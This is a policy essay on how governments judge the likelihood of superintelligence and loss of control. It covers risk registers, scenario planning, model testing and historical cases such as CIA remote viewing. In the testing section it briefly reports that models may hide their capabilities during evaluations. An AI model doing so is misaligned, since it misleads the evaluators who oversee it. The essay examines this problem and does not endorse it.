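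If the yardstick does not apply, the phrase has its everyday meaning, that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously, and no more. A doctor might use it for a 3 per cent chance of a dangerous infection. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of losses if superintelligence arrived by 2031. The Treasury should pay for it if the chance of that is 40 per cent, because the expected saving is £4 billion, but not if the chance is 5 per cent, because the expected saving is then only £500 million.

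The sentence gives no figure and doesn't mention the yardstick, so the Institute could have intended either meaning. The everyday meaning fits better, judging by the Institute's other use of the phrase. If the yardstick applied there too, the Institute would be claiming a broad consensus that the chance of a catastrophe is nearly even. Yet in AI Impacts' 2023 survey the median researcher gave about 5 per cent to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, so the figures don't necessarily contradict each other, but a consensus at 40 per cent or more is hard to believe.

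NDTV's reporter then applied the phrase to a different event, opening the story with a "realistic possibility" that humans might lose control within five years. The quoted sentence is about superintelligence emerging. Losing control is a further step, so it cannot be more likely than superintelligence emerging. If the chance of superintelligence were 45 per cent and the chance of then losing control were one in five, the probability of both would be 9 per cent, which British analysts would call highly unlikely or close to it.

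Ministers are even less precise. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. On the yardstick, that phrase covers everything from 55 per cent to certainty. He also gave no deadline, and almost any country's defences will fail somewhere over enough years, so his estimate means little without a date and a clear description of the breach.

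The American directive also tells analysts not to mix likelihood with confidence in one sentence. Likelihood is the chance of the event, while confidence depends on how good the evidence is. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute mixed them when they wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that capabilities could outrun control. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) described the Institute as "not certain" of this belief, which conveys much less doubt than "highly uncertain".

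### Risk registers

Governments that want to compare hazards usually need at least a rough number for each. The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register put emergencies on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact. Officials described a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard, estimated its likelihood and impact, and placed it on the grid. The lowest likelihood level was below 0.2 per cent and the highest was above 25 per cent. The top impact level began at just over 1,000 deaths.

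Officials looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for deliberate attacks. The method works well for floods over such periods because hydrologists have long records and flood plains change little from year to year.

The following figures are invented, apart from the rough size of the British population, which sets the upper limit of 70 million deaths.

| Hazard | Chance in five years | British deaths | Place on the grid | Expected deaths |
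|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flood | 10% | 100 | Likelihood 4, impact 3 | 10 |
| Pandemic | 10% | 100,000 | Likelihood 4, impact 5 | 10,000 |
| Loss of control of a superintelligence | Between 0.001% and 30% | 70 million | Likelihood 1 to 5, impact 5 | 700 to 21 million |

The third hazard could fall anywhere in the top row of the grid, and nobody can tell from the expected deaths whether it should rank above or below the pandemic. Officials could choose a figure in the middle, but that would present a guess as an official estimate. They could enter the lowest level until better evidence appears, but that would treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the risk is low. Or they could leave the hazard out, which in effect sets its probability at zero.

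The grid also stops at level 5, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same rating as one that kills everybody, although the second would kill 35,000 times as many people in Britain alone.

The time limit leaves out other risks completely. If an event has no chance of happening for ten years and a 1 per cent chance in each year after that, its likelihood is zero over five years and about 14 per cent (1 − 0.99^15) over 25 years. By the time the hazard appeared on its register, a government that needs ten years to negotiate a treaty could not finish one before the danger began.

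A House of Lords committee criticised the national assessment on these grounds in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Officials then looked only two years ahead, and the committee thought the system dealt poorly with unlikely but extreme events. The government later extended this period to five years for hazards that nobody causes on purpose.

Officials kept the register narrow because they use it to plan for emergencies, and they need a definite event in mind to decide how many generators and hospital beds the country needs. In the 2023 edition, they distinguished "acute" risks, which are events of this kind, from "chronic" risks, which weaken a country over time and which departments handle through ordinary policy. They discussed AI mainly among the chronic risks.

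This division of labour is sensible for most subjects, but it fits loss of control badly, because loss of control might develop slowly like a chronic problem and then become irreversible within days.

Critics of the grid also have to be careful about what they replace it with. If officials simply multiply probability by harm, a hazard with unlimited harm gets an infinite score at any probability above zero. The whole budget would then go to whichever hazard was described in the most extreme terms. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to seemingly precise claims about catastrophe and asks people to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the mathematics. It disclaims any special knowledge of AI, but following its advice doesn't require much. An official can ask what would have to happen first, and which of those steps the government could prevent cheaply,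 without settling on a total.

### Scenarios

Scenario planners describe several different futures, then ask how a policy would perform in each. Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, with help from the AI Security Institute and the science department. Every page carries a notice that the document is not a statement of government policy.

To build the set in the original 2023 version, planners chose five large uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes. That made 32 combinations. They removed the self-contradictory ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that were the most varied and informative. The planners kept this method in 2026 but separated out the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty.

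Superintelligence appears in the Take-Off scenario, in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. In this scenario, companies neglect safety as they race, and AI systems with the wrong aims pose severe risks.

The planners did not assess how likely each scenario was, so including Take-Off does not mean that the British government gives it a one in five chance. The experts had voted for variety, and an unlikely future can add more variety than a probable one. The planners also assumed that the British government would do nothing, so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario.

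They did not keep to this restraint throughout. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wrote that the scenarios are not predictions, but then wrote that AI will clearly have "a profound impact by 2030". The key findings state that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Both claims are forecasts, although cautious ones, and have to be justified by evidence rather than by the scenarios.

The planners also argued that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That is too strong, since two more years of data helped persuade them to rewrite the 2023 scenarios. Departments also eventually need at least rough probabilities, because while a policy that works in all five futures is an easy choice, most help in some and waste money in others.

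The best-known example of how people misread a scenario comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a blog post the bank published in June 2025, charts American output per person since 1870, with several lines continuing to 2050. One line shoots upwards because a benign singularity ends scarcity, and another falls because machines become malevolent and people die out. The bank's economists Wynne and Derr, who wrote the post, attached the usual notice that the views were their own.

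Wynne and Derr called both lines hypothetical and found "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They thought it more reasonable to assume that AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade. Output per person has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year, and the AI boost would leave it about 3 per cent higher in 2050 than it would otherwise be.

In the newspaper column *Who's right about AI*, Thornhill nonetheless wrote of a central bank modelling human extinction and described the three scenarios as forecasts. Richey, by contrast, complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that no model, regression or spreadsheet lay behind the two extreme lines.

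Richey was right about the lines but rather unfair to the economists, who had not claimed to calculate them. A line on a chart can illustrate an idea without being a forecast. To forecast, they would have needed to give a probability, or at least argue why and when output should follow that path. But they invited some of the confusion by drawing imagined lines on the same axes as 150 years of real data, which makes both look equally authoritative. Many people will also have seen the chart without the paragraph in which the economists disown its most dramatic parts.

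A more useful way to take an economic singularity seriously is to decide beforehand what signs would show that it was coming. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* considers six signs and tracks three: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for owners of capital, and a rising share for information capital. It leaves out the other three, at least one of them because nobody can measure it reliably and on time. Unlike a line drawn on a chart, data of this kind can prove a scenario wrong.

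Economic data arrive late, however. The Council of Economic Advisers noted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology bought in the 1970s and 1980s. If superintelligence took even a tenth as long to show up in the national accounts, it would appear there too late for the accounts to serve as a warning.

Unlike the Dallas economists, the Council left superintelligence out. It wrote that the implications of AGI deserve further study but were "generally outside the scope" of the paper, which covered specialised AI. It did not call AGI unlikely, and it remarked that a machine able to do everything people do, at a computer's speed, would already be superintelligent.

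The exclusion has a large effect on the numbers. The Council listed estimates of how much AI might raise GDP, from about 1 per cent over ten years to 45 per cent. At the bottom of its table it added a figure of at least 45 per cent from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed that AI could do all human tasks. A note under the table explains that Hanson's figure is a yearly growth rate, but a reader who skims will think that he roughly agreed with the most optimistic of the others. An economy that grows by 45 per cent every year for ten years becomes 1.45^10, or about 41, times as large as it was at the start, while one that is 45 per cent larger after ten years is only 1.45 times its expected size.

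The Council also argued that AI investment, which added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in early 2025, seemed to rule out the lowest estimates. This does not follow, because a data centre counts towards GDP when it is built, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive, and the low estimates were about the effect after ten years.

### Testing models

Of these methods, only direct testing produces new facts about machines. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its American counterpart does similar work with about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press.

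A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has that ability, however sceptical one is about superintelligence. A failure proves less, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or given it too little time or the wrong tools. The model might also hide what it can do, as in the experiments that Bengio's team reported.

Even if a model is honest, its good behaviour in tests is limited evidence of how it will behave in use. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, testers can be fairly confident only that it misbehaves in no more than 1 task in 1,000. This limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, the same rule that was used to estimate the maximum risk of natural extinction, based on how long humanity has survived. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it could still misbehave a thousand times daily. The calculation also assumes that ordinary tasks resemble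 the tests, which is least likely for the rare situations where a loss of control might begin.

The trend in test results is useful for judging the near future. According to GO-Science, the length of software tasks that the best models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a factor of 180, or one doubling every three months. GO-Science warned that the benchmark covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply that models can work as independently in the real world. To predict superintelligence from this trend, an official has to assume that it will continue and that it carries over to other kinds of work, neither of which the tests establish.

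Testers usually examine a model by itself, but accidents also depend on its surroundings. The Korea Times argued that the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 came more from poor oversight and engineering than from mysterious new abilities. If so, even a perfect test of the model could have missed the cause, which lay partly in the oversight and engineering around it. The Turing Institute wants scientists to verify whole systems, including the people and organisations that run them. It added that a "kill switch" is still a metaphor and that nobody has proved one works. In *Navigating the uncharted*, the AI Security Institute admitted that it lacked reliable data on how and why people use advanced AI in different sectors, and with what effect.

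Testing will also get harder as models improve, a point GO-Science included among its key findings. An examiner can mark an answer only by knowing the right one or having some way to check it. A computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof, even one far too difficult for the examiner to have found, but there is no such check for a plan to reform a country's economy or defend it in a war. If a model proposed a plan that seemed wrong to every expert, the examiners could not tell whether the plan was bad or the model had become more capable than they were.

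## What government interest shows and does not show

Congress, MI5 and a United Nations panel have all discussed machines that might outthink people or escape their control. A government can have several reasons for studying a far-future technology, and only some of them depend on whether the technology will ever exist. People who can't check a forecast themselves often look at who takes it seriously, so they may treat official interest as evidence for the forecast. Sceptics may instead attribute that interest to lobbying or to somebody wanting a bigger budget, but both groups are guessing at the government's reasons.

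### How much a study should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose an agency has a 0.9 probability of studying a scenario if it is plausible and 0.6 if it is not, because agencies also look into unlikely things. Learning that the agency has studied the scenario should then multiply the odds that it is plausible by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who started with a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 per cent.

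With the same figures, the absence of an official study is stronger evidence than the existence of one. The agency would ignore a plausible scenario with probability 0.1 and an implausible one with probability 0.4. The absence of a study therefore divides the odds that the scenario is plausible by four, which lowers a 10 per cent probability to less than 3 per cent.

Three independent studies would raise the 10 per cent figure to 27 per cent. If the second and third agencies acted only because the first had, the figure should stay close to 14 per cent.

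Some official acts provide almost no evidence either way about whether an agency expects a singularity. In 2009 NASA's Ames Research Center in California became the home of Singularity University, which Ray Kurzweil had helped to found. According to SpaceNews, the university planned a nine-week graduate programme and short courses for executives, covering ten fields from finance to space. The centre's director, Pete Worden, said it fitted the campus's tradition of supporting innovation. A research centre might welcome such a tenant whether or not it expected a singularity. NASA (2009) later issued a statement to clear up confusion about whether its staff were "Founders" of the university.

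### Remote viewing

US intelligence and defence agencies funded research into psychic powers, with interruptions, from 1972 to 1995. They were mainly interested in remote viewing, in which a person tries to describe a place without having been there. *Parapsychology in Intelligence* (Kress, 1977), written by the CIA's project officer, describes how the work began at the agency. In 1972 analysts obtained films of Soviet subjects apparently moving objects by thought. That August the CIA paid $874 for a demonstration at the Stanford Research Institute. It then approved another $2,500, and by October it was funding a $50,000 project.

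Kress tried to set a proper test before relying on a subject named Pat Price to describe a secret Soviet site. Price had to identify two features that Kress had picked, a tall crane and four structures like oil derricks. He drew an impressive crane but never mentioned the derricks, and Kress and his branch chief decided to relax the requirement. When Kress later asked about the derricks, Price said they were no longer there. New reconnaissance showed that all four were still there, although two were partly dismantled.

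The agency's sceptics could be just as careless. Another subject guessed the state of a random machine with four possible states, and was right 29 per cent of the time in more than 2,500 trials, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Kress had the data checked for patterns in the machine's choices, and none were found. The subject then scored over 28 per cent in another 2,500 trials. Sceptical colleagues replied that there must be some other flaw, but that it was not worth finding.

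A score of 29 per cent over 2,500 trials is very unlikely to be luck. The standard error over n trials is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), which is 0.87 percentage points for 2,500, so the subject was 4.6 standard errors above the 25 per cent expected by chance. At the same rate of success, 10,000 trials would put the subject 9.2 standard errors above chance. The number of standard errors grows with the square root of n whether the subject is psychic or a hidden flaw is giving away some answers. SRI International, as the institute was later called, reviewed its own work from 1973 to 1988 and counted 25,449 trials. It put the odds against chance at better than 2 × 10^20 to 1 and called this "convincing, if not conclusive" evidence. Such odds rule out luck, but a flaw in the method could produce them just as a psychic power could.

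In 1995 the CIA hired a private non-profit organisation to evaluate the Defense Intelligence Agency's remote viewing programme, which Congress had asked the CIA to consider taking over. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) describes a review by a panel that included a statistician sympathetic to the paranormal, a sceptical psychologist and two specialists in research methods who were new to the subject. The panel agreed that hits had occurred more often than chance would predict. But the experiments had used the same viewers, judge and photographs, so nobody could tell what had caused the hits. The agencies that received the programme's reports found them vague, and no intelligence operation had ever relied on one. The evaluators advised against continuing the programme, and it closed that year.

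The evaluation was less neutral than it looked. David Goslin, who co-wrote it, had overseen a 1988 review that found little or no support for remote viewing, and Kress's account suggests the CIA had long feared ridicule. But the finding that no operation had used the reports did not depend on anyone's opinion of psychic powers.

The long funding therefore did not show that the effect was real. Agencies kept paying for research after the negative 1988 review, and researchers carried out perhaps 50 to 100 more studies between 1986 and 1995.

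### The atomic bomb

Governments are sometimes right to take a strange idea seriously. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, in which he said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, which initially received $6,000 for research. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was much too low, but earlier estimates had run to tons. A British government committee examined the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, four years before the first one exploded.

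The US government first spent $6,000 on uranium, or roughly $18,000 in 1972 prices. The CIA was spending more than that on remote viewing within months of the first demonstration. Someone who knew only the budgets could not have told which of the two was real.

The evidence would have been a much better guide than government interest. Physicists in several countries split uranium themselves within weeks of hearing that it had been done, and any competent physicist could check and correct Frisch and Peierls's calculation. At the CIA, Kress found that repeating an experiment with the same psychic gave inconsistent results.

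In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Lord Browne recalled that some scientists had worried that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argued that nobody can give a similar assurance about superintelligence, because no method of controlling it is in sight. RUSI, a defence think tank, published the piece as a personal commentary with a disclaimer.

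That is a good reason for caution, but nobody can show by calculation that a superintelligence would escape control either, or when one will exist. As with uranium research, outsiders can repeat many tests of what today's AI models do. But AI has no counterpart to critical mass, the amount of material needed to make a bomb work, which engineers could calculate before they had a bomb.

### Five explanations

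At least five explanations can account for official interest in superintelligence, and more than one may be true. Each predicts something an outsider can look for.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | The spending is small, and officials set a stopping point and respect it |
| New evidence | Interest follows a particular finding, and falls if the finding turns out to be wrong |
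| Competition for budgets | An agency asks for more money whether its results are alarming or reassuring |
| Signalling to rivals | Officials publicise the work widely and do less than they announce |
| Outside influence | Officials repeat a group's requests, and lose interest when contact with it ends |

Precaution explains many strange projects. In 2011 NASA Ames and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, were studying how to organise a century of work towards travel to another star. DARPA contributed $1 million and NASA $100,000, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Look Inside the 100 Year Starship Idea* (2011). More than 150 people and groups answered a first request for ideas, and some applied to join the crew.

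Even a one in a hundred chance of a by-product worth $110 million would have justified the expense, whether or not anyone ever built a starship. According to The Space Review, David Neyland of DARPA expected earlier benefits for spaceflight and defence, and he admitted that the agencies might award no grant if every proposal looked weak. The government would "bow out" after choosing a winner, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA launches 100-year quest to send humans to the stars*.

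DARPA chose the Dorothy Jemison Foundation for Excellence, led by the former astronaut Mae Jemison, for an award that SpaceNews expected to be worth $500,000. The foundation's *Mae Jemison and Team Establish 100 Year Starship* (2012) then announced the goal of making interstellar travel a reality by 2112. DARPA could fund a small organisation to pursue that goal without predicting that it would succeed.

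New evidence is hard to separate from publicity as a cause of government interest in superintelligence. Much official work on the subject followed the success of ChatGPT, which impressed experts but also drew heavy press coverage. The State Department's contract with Gladstone AI is an exception, because the department invited bids a month before ChatGPT appeared. Public excitement about the chatbot can't explain that decision, although private briefings from Gladstone's founders may.

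The case for the budget explanation is also strong. A new threat can justify new staff, and the officials who know most about it usually work for the agency that would hire them. When the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute sent the prime minister their warning in November 2026, part of an extra £500 million in the budget was for testing frontier models, the Institute's own work. However, an agency interested only in money would have little reason to publish reassuring results, and the Institute helps to run the international Safety Report, whose findings on current systems had been fairly reassuring.

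Office politics can sustain or end a project. The CIA stopped funding psychic research in the 1970s partly because the head of one office thought the office's charter did not cover research, so the end of funding was also poor evidence about whether psychic effects were real.

### Rivals who copy each other

Governments often study an idea because a rival does. In the late 1950s two French magazines reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard the submarine *Nautilus*. The US government denied it, and an American magazine later showed that the story was made up. *Paranormal Phenomena* (Van Dyke and Juncosa 1973), a RAND study for the Pentagon, says the articles nevertheless prompted Soviet researchers to resume work on telepathy after a gap of about twenty years. American visitors to the Soviet Union were still being asked about the *Nautilus* in the 1970s. By then, films of the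 Soviet work had interested the CIA.

Each country treated the other's interest as a sign that the effect might be real, and the Soviet revival started with an invented story. Governments could reinforce each other's interest in AGI in a similar way. The American commission that proposed a race in 2024 cited China's progress, and Chinese officials could cite that proposal as a reason to speed up.

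Van Dyke and Juncosa also tested a rumour, reported by Western visitors, that the Soviet Union spent 12 to 20 million roubles a year on the subject. At the average Soviet cost of 2,700 roubles per research employee, that would pay for roughly 4,000 to 7,000 people, or 200 to 300 at each of the twenty centres that visitors had described. Nobody had reported a centre near that size, so the rumour was probably a gross exaggeration. Analysts could test a rumoured AGI programme the same way, by estimating how many chips, engineers and power stations it would need and checking whether anyone has seen them.

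The two researchers compared American and Soviet efforts without judging whether the reported results were plausible. They wrote that if paranormal phenomena existed, the Soviet approach was more likely to lead to practical uses. A minister who forgets that condition may start a race towards something impossible.

None of this was signalling in the strict sense, because a government can't impress a rival with a programme it keeps secret. The clearest recent possible signal is the US decision to rename all AI "Super Intelligence", which was very public and cost little. The US government may have aimed it at voters and investors as much as at China.

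### Promises that become commitments

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about future technology affect present decisions, and they describe a common sequence. A promise attracts money and staff before there is anything to sell. To keep the money, researchers turn the promise into a timetable, which their sponsors start to treat as an obligation. Other organisations join for fear of missing out, which makes the promise look more credible. Eventually so many jobs and reputations depend on the promise that it becomes difficult to abandon.

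Remote viewing went through part of this sequence quickly. Less than two years after the $874 demonstration, the CIA started a larger project that, in Kress's words, "proceeded on the premise that the phenomena existed". Its staff were supposed to develop and use the ability, although nobody had yet established that it existed.

A promise can also be partly self-fulfilling. For decades, chip companies planned on the number of components on a chip doubling about every two years. They invested enough to keep that pace, partly because they expected their competitors to do the same.

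Scholars have similarly read national AI strategies as stories in which AI will inevitably transform society, rival countries are already pursuing it, and the government must therefore lead. Such a strategy can persuade ministries and investors to work towards the same goal. But its confident forecasts are there partly to persuade, so they are weaker evidence about the future than they appear, much like the timetable in the 2007 congressional study of nanotechnology.

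This approach explains how a promise gains supporters but can't show whether the promise is sound, since the atomic bomb, which worked, attracted money, staff and momentum in much the same way.

### Campaigners and companies

Campaigners were openly involved in the House of Lords debates of early 2026. According to Hansard, Lord Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI in the first debate, and Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it in the second. Lord Clement-Jones said that more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties backed the group's British campaign, which seeks a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI.

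Foster asked the government for much the same things as Fairfax had three weeks earlier. The same group had supported both peers, so their speeches are closer to one piece of evidence than two. An active campaign also makes such speeches likely whether or not the danger is real, so they are weak evidence that it is (the Bayesian likelihood ratio is close to 1).

AI companies have more routine access to the same government. Two days before Hunt's debate, the science department announced that AI specialists would spend a year building open-source tools for public services, with $1 million from Meta. Baroness Lloyd, the minister from that department who answered Hunt, credited "close collaboration with AI labs" for the AI Security Institute's ability to test their models.

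Officials need this contact because they can't examine a model that its owner won't share. It also gives the companies regular meetings with the people who might regulate them, and something valuable to withhold. Neither arrangement proves that a company has changed a policy. Campaigners' influence is also easier to see than companies', because a peer's speech is public, including any thanks, while most working meetings between officials and engineers leave no public transcript.

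A claim is not false just because someone lobbied for it. Szilard was lobbying when he went to Einstein, hoping Einstein's name would get the president's attention, and he was right about uranium. An official who repeats a lobbyist's claim adds little to the evidence for it, but the lobbyist may have had good evidence.

One check is whether people with different interests agree. In the January debate, Clement-Jones said that no method exists for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The AI Security Institute depends on the companies' cooperation, so it has a reason not to alarm them needlessly, but its directors expressed similar doubts about safety methods in their November letter. Their claim was slightly weaker than Clement-Jones's, but it supports the campaigners' concern better than another speech written with the campaigners' help would.

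### Costly actions and changes of mind

A government reveals more about its beliefs by spending heavily or making sacrifices than by ordering a study, but those beliefs may be false even if officials hold them sincerely.

Suppose officials come to believe in a scenario with probability 0.6 if it is plausible and 0.2 if it is not. They take a costly step with probability 0.5 if they believe in it, and 0.01 if they don't. The chance of the costly step is then

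- 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.304 if the scenario is plausible;
- 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108 if it is not.

Officials who believe the scenario is plausible are fifty times as likely to take the step as those who doubt it, so the step shows fairly clearly what they think. But it multiplies the odds that the scenario is plausible by only 2.8, which would raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 24 per cent. With these figures, no action by the officials could multiply the odds by more than 3, because they are only three times as likely to believe the scenario is plausible when it is as when it isn't.

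A costly policy is good evidence that a government takes the danger of superintelligence seriously only if the policy is hard to explain in any other way. Britain would have good reason to spend more on defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks even if superintelligence were impossible. A decision to halt a profitable and apparently harmless training run would be much stronger evidence, since few governments would accept the loss unless they took that danger seriously.

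A sceptical agency's change of mind can be stronger evidence than a study or a large budget, because such an agency usually needs a good reason to admit that it was wrong. If it had a 20 per cent chance of changing its mind when the scenario is plausible and a 4 per cent chance when it is not, the change would multiply the odds that the scenario is plausible by five, raising a probability of 10 per cent to about 36 per cent.

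That calculation assumes that the same people changed their minds, which is often false. In May 1973 managers told Kress not to expand his project because it could cause embarrassment while investigators were looking into the CIA's part in Watergate. By February 1974 the agency had a new director and new office heads, who were impressed by the data, and a larger project began. More doubtful office heads then took over, and the funding stopped. A striking experiment in the summer of 1973 had helped revive the project, but the changes of personnel explain much of the pattern.

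The British government's tone changed more than its policy between January and November 2026, and the change in tone has the same complication. Andy Burnham was not yet prime minister in January, so part of the difference may be due to him personally. But he could also point to evidence that did not exist when ministers answered the Lords, including the Institute's newer measurements of AI's cyber abilities.
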